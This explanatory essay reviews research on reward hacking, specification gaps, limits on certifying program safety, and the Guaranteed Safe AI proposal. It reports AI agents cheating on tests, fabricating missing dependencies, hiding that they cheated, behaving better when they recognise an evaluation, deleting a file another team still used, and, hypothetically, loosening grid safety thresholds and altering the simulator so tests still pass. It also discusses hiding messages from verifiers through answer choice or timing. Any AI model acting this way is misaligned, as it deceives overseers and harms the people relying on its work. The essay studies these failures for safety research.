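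The 2026 paper extends the theory to a system that plans with a faulty model of its environment. Even with the right reward, such a system may rank two policies in the wrong order, much as a proof's guarantee can fail when the proof assumes something false about the environment. This is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, and using a finite set doesn't guarantee avoiding it.

Unhackability may be stricter than anyone needs. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, yet the existence of such a policy, with low proxy reward and enormous true reward, is enough to make its reward hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when maximising the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy under which the two rewards are correlated.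 In the square-root example, moving from an equal split to the split worth 4.24 is hacking by this standard, but moving there from shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 8.5, worth 3.92, is not.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A designer who knows exactly what they want may still be unable to express it as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed this way.

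Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and may leave the window open in either, but not in both. The designer wants all three permitted policies to be optimal. Under a Markov reward, if the robot loses nothing by opening either window alone, it also loses nothing by opening both. Any Markov reward that makes the three permitted policies optimal therefore makes the forbidden one optimal too.

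If the three good policies may differ in score, a small penalty for each open window resolves this example. The designer can also add memory to the state, so that the reward in one room can depend on the window in the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and others later resolved one of their own counterexamples by enlarging the state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that Markovian rewards also cannot express some tasks that balance several objectives, avoid risk or depend on what could have happened.

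### Updating the proxy

The incomplete-proxy theorem assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can replace it at regular intervals. Replacing the proxy does not by itself guarantee any improvement, because a wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. Switching the robot off at once then gives the best worst-case guarantee.

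Combining updates to the proxy with a limit on side effects gives better results. At each step, the proxy includes only the two attributes where an extra unit of resource would add the most and the least value, and the robot must leave the others unchanged. Suppose value is the sum of the square roots of three attributes' shares, which start at 1, 2 and 6, for a value of 4.86. The robot first evens out the 1 and the 6, which gives shares of 3.5, 2 and 3.5 and raises value to 5.16. Evening out the 2 and one of the 3.5s raises it to 5.19. Further steps approach the optimum of 5.20, although no single proxy includes all three attributes.

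However, the designer has to know how much every attribute matters at each step, including the ones the current proxy leaves out. The method therefore helps someone who can communicate only part of what they value at a time, but not someone who has forgotten an attribute. The robot must also leave the designer free to change the proxy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that requires less of the designer. The method uses feedback to correct a proxy reward function until maximising it does at least as well as a reference policy, which rules out hacking in the looser sense.

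### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another approach keeps the faulty proxy but limits how hard the system optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. These points form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward are two directions in that space, separated by an angle.

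Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the point reaches a face. The point then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the rewards is at most θ, and the point is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The angle between the true reward and the direction of travel is at most φ + θ, so the true reward must still be rising if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees. The designer can check this without seeing the true reward. The proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate, and φ + θ is less than 90 degrees exactly when cos φ is greater than sin θ. Training should therefore stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its maximum rate.

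In the cleaning example, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is about 35 degrees from the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy rises at less than 58% of its fastest rate. If the kitchen were ten times as valuable as each of the other rooms, the angle would be about 82 degrees and the threshold would be 99%.

The bound θ is a margin against error in the specification itself, whereas the earlier margins were against disturbances to a system's behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but if the experts overlook the same attribute as the designer, the estimate will be too small. The loss can then be as bad as with no early stopping, while an estimate that is too large keeps the policy safe but stops training sooner than necessary.

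They tested the rule in small simulated environments, with proxies made by blending two random rewards. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, though this is weak evidence of how often the same happens with rewards people write for real tasks. With the correct angle, early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

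### Coding agents that pass the tests

AI developers now train coding agents largely on whether their code passes a set of tests, which makes the tests a proxy reward. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures what models do when the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that on hard problems, frontier coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

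*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents whose job was to set up existing software so that its tests would run. When a required component was missing, some agents wrote a replacement, and the tests passed. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but did not prevent it. The paper also describes a benchmark of 30 programming tasks that measures the gap between pass rates on visible tests of single features and pass rates on hidden tests of how the features work together.

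*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on five models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

By December, models differed widely in how often they hacked their rewards. The security firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. More capable models therefore don't necessarily cheat more, at least in scenarios like these. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Like an incomplete proxy, the request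 covered space but left out the other team's work.

A low cheating rate on a test may not carry over to other tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a quick, tentative study by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a benchmark, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a line that identified it as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. Its low cheating rate on the benchmark may therefore come partly from recognising tests.

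### How much a safe reward must specify

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when the harm would become catastrophic. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any change accepted.

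They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and a system that knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V. This lies between the value of acting with no information, which is useless but harmless, and the much lower value of competently maximising an arbitrary reward. To stay above V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

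(1/a) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here a is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one outcome, and q is the average true reward from maximising the best reward function chosen without information, plus half the standard deviation. The bound grows as a or q shrinks. A small a matters because the outcome the designer specified may be unattainable, so the reward function must also identify acceptable alternatives.

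Marklund and colleagues' conclusion that the requirement is prohibitive depends heavily on the numbers used. With V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and a = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. They reach millions of terabytes by supposing that specifying one outcome takes terabytes. But by their own approximation, the relevant quantity is the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which is about ten bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe. The formula gives only a minimum, so the true requirement could be far larger, but nobody has measured how rare or attainable safe outcomes are.

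The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people generalise, so a designer who objects to one blackout need not list every other blackout. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely lowers the bound, because they expect the outcomes in a group to be either all attainable or all unattainable.

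They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies are better than others in the actual environment, then even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting without any, as long as the system optimises it only weakly. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

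## Theorems on what finite sets of rules can certify

Several theorems appear to show that no finite set of rules could make an AI system safe. People cite them for three claims: that designers cannot write down what they intend, that nobody can check whether a system follows a written rule, and that nobody can know whether a written rule captures what the designer intends.

Goldbach's conjecture shows that a statement can be easy to write but hard to prove, and that a proof can pass every check without proving the intended statement. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes one line to write down, but it dates from 1742 and was still open in November 2026. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version in Lean. Instead of requiring two primes to add up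 to the target, it uses a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so 3 + 3 counts as a solution for 20 and every other even target from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers accepted the proof, but an audit of 999,998 targets found that 3 + 3 was right only for 6.

Limits on what a specification can express usually apply to one particular language. For example, ordinary signal temporal logic cannot express a total time, and Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a simpler case. If a language's only tests have the form "is n at least k?", it cannot describe the even numbers, because a finite formula has a largest k and gives the same answer for all numbers above it. Adding a test for evenness lets the language describe them.

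No language has a finite rule for every way of dividing infinitely many programs into permitted and forbidden ones. One can number a language's finite rules 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such list can cover all the divisions. Pérez-Acle points out that this counting argument does not identify an uncovered division that anyone would want.

### The finite-rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle's main theorem is about checking. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The programs can carry out any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The paper considers three rules, one at a time:

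- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden act.
- Secrecy: the program publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
- Response: the program eventually answers every input.

The gatekeeper must base each decision on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a mechanical check can accept or reject in finite time. For instance, "step 1,001" could certify that a program is unsafe, because the gatekeeper can run the program for 1,001 steps and see the forbidden act. A rulebook is a procedure for checking certificates, and it covers every program that has a certificate it would accept. Pérez-Acle calls a rulebook complete if it covers every program in a category, such as all the safe ones. A complete specification, by contrast, is one without a gap.

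The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Running a program that stops will eventually confirm that it does. If a rulebook covered exactly the programs that never stop, one could run a program while searching for a certificate that it never stops. One of the two would always succeed, which would solve the halting problem. Therefore no such rulebook exists.

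Now take any program M and use it to build others:

| Rule | New program | If M never stops | If M stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Run M, then perform the forbidden act | complies | violates |
| Secrecy | Run M, then publish the secret | complies | violates |
| Secrecy | If the secret is 0, publish 0; if it is 1, run M, then publish 0 | violates | complies |
| Response | On input n, run M for n steps; loop forever if M has stopped, otherwise answer | complies | violates |
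| Response | Run M, then answer | violates | complies |

A rulebook that covered exactly the safe programs would cover the program in the top row exactly when M never stops. It would therefore certify that M never stops, which no rulebook can do for every M. The other rows work the same way, and the results are:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
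|---|---|---|
| Safety | yes | no |
| Secrecy | no | no |
| Response | no | no |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | yes | yes |

Evidence can confirm some leaks, such as those where the two runs publish different values in the same position. But if one run has published a 0 and the other has published nothing, the second run may just be slow.

Evidence can confirm that each program in a category belongs there only if a finite record of visible events is enough to show it and nothing the program does later can reverse it. This condition holds for "has performed a forbidden act" but not for "will never perform a forbidden act". It also fails for "answers every input", because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

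Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who want checkable rules to require visible acts, such as publishing a signed attestation before acting. However, rewording a rule to make it checkable can separate it from what the designer intended, since a program could publish the attestation and then do something the designer would never accept.

### Programs without a certificate

One program goes through the even numbers and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle tested it for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every time. The test does catch some delayed violations, such as that of a similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, which failed at step 1,001.

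A program like this may gain a certificate later. A weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three). The Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026) states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has proved this version and that Lean has checked the proof. If a program performs the forbidden act only on finding a counterexample to the weaker version, that proof now certifies that the program is safe.

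The theorem therefore shows that no single rulebook certifies every safe program, though it does not put any particular safe program beyond proof. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe but has no certificate. Someone could add it to the rulebook, but the same construction would then produce another safe program that the new rulebook does not certify.

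### Rules about pairs of runs

Like the ban on timing leaks in processors, the secrecy rule concerns pairs of runs, not single ones. Suppose someone tries to express secrecy as a set of acceptable runs, and approves a program if all its runs are in the set. Three programs show why this fails:

| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Keeps the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
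| Always publishes 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Always publishes 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Publishes the secret | 0 | 1 | no |

If the set allows both programs that keep the secret, it must contain all four of their runs. Both runs of the leaking program are among those four, so the set also allows that program.

Computer scientists call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. One can still define a gap and a margin for them by treating each pair of runs as a single behaviour, much as the two-copy checks on processors do. Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing, unlike the processor check for leaks. A program therefore complies if it publishes 0 quickly for one secret and slowly for the other, even though anyone who timed the output could learn the secret.

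### Time limits and partial lists

If a rule applies only to the first T steps, the gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program for T steps. No method that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the gatekeeper's method on its own code, then perform the forbidden act if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever it leaves the program enough time to act within the T steps. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs built to defeat them in this way, with T ranging from 8 to 1,024. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for all T steps gave the right answers.

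Real computers have finite memory, which makes every case decidable in principle. But a program with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ states, and in the worst case a check takes roughly that many steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

A gatekeeper can avoid this problem by not trying to classify every program. Suppose it must admit some programs, because people need them, and may admit or reject others. It can then use any checkable list that includes all the required programs and none that break the rule. The Linux kernel does something similar with small extension programs. It admits only those that its verifier can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

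Simple lists can reject many models that have the desired property. Pérez-Acle applied some to every possible model with three, four or five states. The safety list, which admitted only models in which the forbidden act appears nowhere, covered 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The secrecy list admitted only models that publish nothing, and its coverage of the models that preserve secrecy fell from 35.3% with three states to 10.9% with five.

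No finite list of rules can make a gatekeeper admit *every* safe program and reject every unsafe one, so the designer must specify which programs people need. An omission from that specification is easier to notice than a gap in the safety rules, because the gatekeeper will reject a program that someone wants to run.

### The 2.2 million random programs

To see how often tests fail on ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones with 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

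Longer tests also stopped missing leaks, but they still rejected some programs that kept the secret. They wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Tests of 4,096 steps made 5,434 such errors. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence whatever the secret, but at a different speed for each secret, so one run was ahead of the other at any cut-off.

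Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is rare for ordinary programs but certain for those written to defeat the gatekeeper. The low error rates warrant some caution because they leave out programs Pérez-Acle could not classify, some of which may have very late violations. Random programs are also a poor guide to what an AI system would submit if its training rewarded getting past the gatekeeper.

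### Checking and writing

Pérez-Acle stresses that each of the three rules has a short, exact description in ordinary arithmetic. The safety rule, for instance, is that for every number t, the program does not perform the forbidden act within t steps. The theorem therefore limits how completely programs can be checked against the rules, not whether the rules can be written down. If the safety rule is exactly what the designer wants, the specification has no gap, even though no rulebook can certify every program that meets it. If the designer has forbidden the wrong act, even a perfect check would not help.

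By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a certified system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only systems that are no longer general can have a lasting certificate.

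A designer needs to certify one system, not every possible system, so that inference is too strong. In Pérez-Acle's setting, a program whose code lacks the forbidden instruction is safe and can still carry out any computation. If it can only rewrite itself into other programs that lack the instruction, its certificate remains valid.

Testing a system without reading its code has a different limit. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers systems that can detect signs of an evaluation. Two such systems may behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere, so an evaluator cannot tell from the tests which one they have. More computing power would not help, because the test results do not contain the missing information. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and its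 behaviour changed when the signal was only implicit.

### An argument from information theory

Another argument, from 2025, is about writing. It uses information theory to claim that nobody can ever specify harm completely.

Let O be whether harm occurs in a given situation, and R what the specification records about that situation. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about harm, in bits. The mutual information I(O; R) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when one knows R. The argument's central inequality is:

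I(O; R) < H(O)

The difference between the two sides is H(O | R), the uncertainty about harm that remains given R. The inequality therefore holds exactly when the recorded information does not determine whether harm occurs. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The theorem explains why a better learning algorithm cannot recover information the data lack, but it does not show that any information is missing. That claim comes from the argument's premise that harm is external to the specification.

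The premise fails in simple cases. Suppose the only harm is a lift moving with its door open, and that the door is open half the time and the lift moves half the time, independently. Harm then occurs in a quarter of cases, so H(O) is 0.811 bits.

| What the specification records | I(O; R) | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Door and movement | 0.811 | 0 |
| Door only | 0.311 | 0.5 |

If the specification records both variables, they determine whether harm occurs, and the strict inequality is false.

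A rule can prevent all the harm without using all the relevant information. "The door must never open" does this using only the state of the door, though it makes the lift useless. A rule can also carry full information about harm and still be a bad rule. "The lift must always move with its door open" perfectly separates harmful cases from harmless ones, so its verdicts carry the full 0.811 bits, but it permits only the harmful cases.

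A defender could reply that real lifts cause other kinds of harm, such as trapping people between floors. The argument relies on an idea from philosophy, that no set of rules can fully capture a concept like harm. This may be true of harm in general, but the inequality assumes it and so gives it no independent support.

### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, does not claim that formal rules cannot represent values. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025, instead finds fault with fixing the rules. It combines three difficulties:

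- Data about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so any fixed weighting sacrifices something important.
- A system's own operation can change what the words in its rules mean.

For example, a rule might require an AI system to be transparent, which at first means giving clear explanations. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful to the system's actual reasoning, and the rule does not specify which.

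Spizzirri partly agrees that people can solve the problem by revising the rule, but argues that current updating methods replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri proposes an "open specification", in which a system's values and concepts develop continuously through interaction with people.

This answer shows that a revised rule can go out of date again, but not that it will do serious harm before the next revision. Laws also stay fixed between amendments. The risk depends largely on whether people notice a problem in time, which is hard when the unwanted behaviour passes every check. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. The main worry is autonomous systems that exploit a rule's faults faster than people can correct them.

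Revisions can also go wrong because AI systems may change the values people use to judge them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, suggests that widespread use of AI could make people more willing to let it act on its own. A later revision might then relax a rule that people would once have wanted to keep. Großmann discusses a proposal to adopt whatever principles a fair process produces, but objects that someone must then define a fair process.

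Spizzirri acknowledges that under open specification, a system's values could develop in unwanted directions, someone could manipulate them, and the rules for monitoring their development might themselves become fixed. Spizzirri also sees some merit in the objection that "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution.

Proofs and robustness margins both refer to a particular specification S. If S changes continuously, a result about an earlier version may not apply to the current one. Periodic revision at least keeps each version fixed long enough for engineers to check a system against it.

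## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal to specify safety for advanced systems

None of those theorems prevents engineers from certifying one system against one fixed specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this for advanced AI. It argues that testing cannot give enough confidence in a system that might cause a catastrophe, because testers can miss serious failures and the system may recognise a test and behave differently. It calls for developers to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, as society already expects for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

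The guarantee depends on three components:

- A world model predicts the effects of actions. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set allows for events whose probabilities nobody knows, such as what a particular person will do.
- A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy in a given world model. The number might be the probability that someone gets hurt.
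- A verifier calculates or estimates that number, ideally with a proof that others can check.

The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes an action or plan, and a gatekeeper allows the proposal only if the verifier shows that the number is within agreed limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". The model can therefore omit effects that the specification overlooks. If a specification for a power grid mentions only blackouts, the model need not include electricity prices, and then nobody studying its predictions would see that the AI was about to make heating unaffordable.

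### Eight levels of specification

The framework ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked as planned. The last column of this table adds what must be true for a system that meets the specification to behave as its designer intends.

| Level | Specification | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Every behaviour is acceptable |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | The judges see and recognise every unacceptable behaviour |
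| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | The text covers every case, and the AI reads it as the writers meant it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal properties for a few limited aims | Nothing outside those aims matters, or something else takes care of it |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply concepts such as "injury" | The networks recognise each concept even in situations unlike their training data |
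| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | The auditors notice missing parts as well as wrong ones |
| 6 | Hand-written formal properties meant to be comprehensive | The writers have thought of every kind of harm |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Nothing further, because the level is complete by definition |

Most of the specifications in the earlier cases belong to level 3. A higher level does not guarantee a smaller gap. The specification "This machine must not make any DNA sequence on this list" may be complete for its purpose, while a hundred-page specification of harm in general may leave out something important. Level 5 relies on a skill that people lacked in the capture-the-flag experiments.

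Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system may exploit a proxy for harm as it would a proxy reward. Partly for this reason, they exclude specifications that set no upper limit on how well a system can score. Once a system has fully satisfied a bounded specification, it gains nothing by optimising further, unlike a system that maximises a reward.

That reduces only part of the pressure. Training will still select the best-performing policy among those that pass the safety check, so it will favour one that causes an unlisted harm if doing so makes the task easier.

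### Published behaviour rules as specifications

AI companies already use level 2 specifications when they publish plain-language documents describing how their language models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for faults in such documents by finding cases where models disagree. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between values, and compared the responses of twelve frontier models. Where the models disagreed strongly, their responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere.

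The study found three kinds of fault. Suppose a user wants help with a plan to stake all their savings on a new business.

- Principles can contradict each other. If one rule requires the model to follow the user's wishes and another requires it to protect the user's finances, every response may break one of them. In the terms used for Dafny contracts, the specification is infeasible for this input.
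- Rules can be too coarse to separate good responses from poor ones. A careful analysis of the risks and a one-line warning might both comply, which makes the specification weak.
- Wording can be ambiguous. If "support the user" could mean either encouragement or frank criticism, two readers will disagree about which responses the rule allows.

Like the two-circuit test for processors, this method looks for different outputs from the same input, but here a difference is weaker evidence of a fault in the text. The researchers found that families of models have systematically different priorities, which may come from their training rather than from ambiguity. Agreement does not prove that the text is complete either, because all twelve models could misread it in the same way. The study covered rules about a model's character, and the researchers suggest extending the method to rules about safety.

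Even so, comparing models is an easy way to find cases that a person should review. The person still has to decide what the rule should require.

### A limit on harm relative to doing nothing

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives an example of a formal specification. It limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. In slightly simplified notation:

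P(for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω)) < 1/10,000

Here ω stands for everything unknown, such as the weather and which equipment will fail. For each possible ω, one runs the world model twice, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. The case counts if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The total probability of the cases that count must be below one in 10,000.

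Suppose the AI manages a power grid that serves 60 million people. The table applies the formula to four invented controllers.

| What the controller does | Probability that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 1 in 5,000 chance of harming one person | 0.0002 | fails |
| Has a 1 in 20,000 chance of harming all 60 million | 0.00005 | passes |
| Always turns a minor injury that someone would have had anyway into a fatal one | 0 | passes |
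| Does nothing while a blackout injures people | 0 | passes |

The formula does not account for the number of victims. The first controller fails with an average of 0.0002 victims, while the second passes with an average of 3,000. The formula also does not account for severity, because "Harmed" is either true or false, and it does not require the AI to prevent harm.

A controller's margin is the limit of 1/10,000 minus the probability that counts toward it. The last two controllers have a margin of the full 1/10,000, the largest possible. The gap is therefore as deep as that margin, and the transfer condition never applies. Dalrymple also wants specifications of task success, which could rule out the idle controller. But the controller that makes injuries fatal might run the grid very well and so satisfy them.

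The chance of harm also grows with the length of a run. If the limit applies to each day separately and the controller stays just below it, the chance of at least one such harm in ten years is about 31%, assuming the days are independent.

The formula does not define "Harmed". A later version of Dalrymple's plan uses "Injured" as its example, which is easier to define but leaves out harms such as financial loss. The 2024 framework defines harm more generally. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility for the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

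Suppose the default is 0.7, and the AI leaves a hospital without power (utility 0.2) when it could have restored power (0.9). The first formula counts no harm, because doing nothing would also have left the hospital without power. The new definition counts harm. With a default of 0.1, however, the same inaction would count as harmless, so whether the definition captures what the designer intends now depends largely on the choice of default.

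All these probabilities come from the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proved specification should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in 100,000, the chance that the model is wrong at some point in a day could be as high as 2.4 in 10,000, more than twice the limit on harm.

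### Whether the world model can be good enough

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the framework, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that the lander's software was free of certain bugs, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely.

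Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A cautious model allows for everything that could happen, along with some things that could not, so a system that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Such a model may also reject some safe systems.

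Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how to identify dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. Ammann proposes a narrower check that compares each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

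This answers the objection about simulation, but it narrows the specification, and a cautious model protects people only from the harms that the specification names. The framework's own example covers toxic substances as well as pathogens, but "cannot enter human cells" leaves out DNA that encodes a toxin and viruses that destroy crops.

Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that a biosafety board should list the permitted sequences and the machine should refuse all others. Given the list, engineers could specify this rule completely. But the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and no check would catch a mistake on the list.

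### Partial specifications for bounded tasks

Some object that no formal specification can capture what people mean by safety. Ammann answers that many tasks do not need such a specification. For a given task, engineers can specify which states the system must never enter without specifying the rest of human values. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

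One design reduces the work further. An advanced AI controls the system, a simpler backup can take over, and the verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety. If the AI runs a chemical reactor, for example, the verifier must prove that the reactor will not become too hot for the backup to cool, but it does not have to prove that the AI's plan is wise.

The design makes the AI easier to verify, but it doesn't make the definition of safety more complete. Somebody must still define the safe states, and if the definition covers temperature and pressure but not what flows into the river, the AI can pollute the river while the backup remains able to cool the reactor.

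Ammann adds that other AI systems could search for counterexamples to a draft specification, and that most approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people specify and what they intend. An explicit specification lets outsiders see what the developer has chosen, which is an advantage over a rule hidden in training data. But visitors to a website could inspect the grid formula for months without noticing that it ignores the number of victims.

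Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the framework took shape but remains unconvinced. In a comment that is evidently his, he complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He calls the claim that people will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible" and the proposal "vaporware". He supports monitoring AI systems while they run, but says a real guarantee would make this pointless.

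The last point is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but not of monitoring. A proof depends on assumptions, which engineers can keep checking afterwards, as Bosch's engineers did with their processor proofs. Another commenter replied to the "vaporware" criticism that the framework was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it.

His complaint about feasibility and importance is harder to answer. Ammann replies that safe AI for narrow tasks could secure power grids, water supplies and software, which would limit the damage a dangerous AI elsewhere could do. This benefit is plausible, but it would protect people from the dangerous AI without making that AI safer.

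### Systems that influence people

Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not do this, or build a cautious model of the human mind.

Ammann's post gives a partial answer, which is to limit how much the AI can communicate. Suppose an AI must plan a delivery route and prove to a verifier that this route, and no other, meets the specification. The AI can then only give that route or decline to answer, so it controls at most one bit of information. If eight routes were acceptable, it could hide a three-bit message in its choice among them.

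This requires a strong specification, as defined earlier. When several answers are acceptable, designers would have to add an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the route that comes first alphabetically. If the one permitted answer is harmful, the AI can only give it or decline.

The bits add up over repeated use, so after 30 answers or refusals, the AI has chosen one of more than a billion possible patterns. Another commenter suggests capping the total number of bits, but nobody knows what cap would be safe. The commenter also points out that an AI might send signals through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses, much as processors leak secrets through timing.

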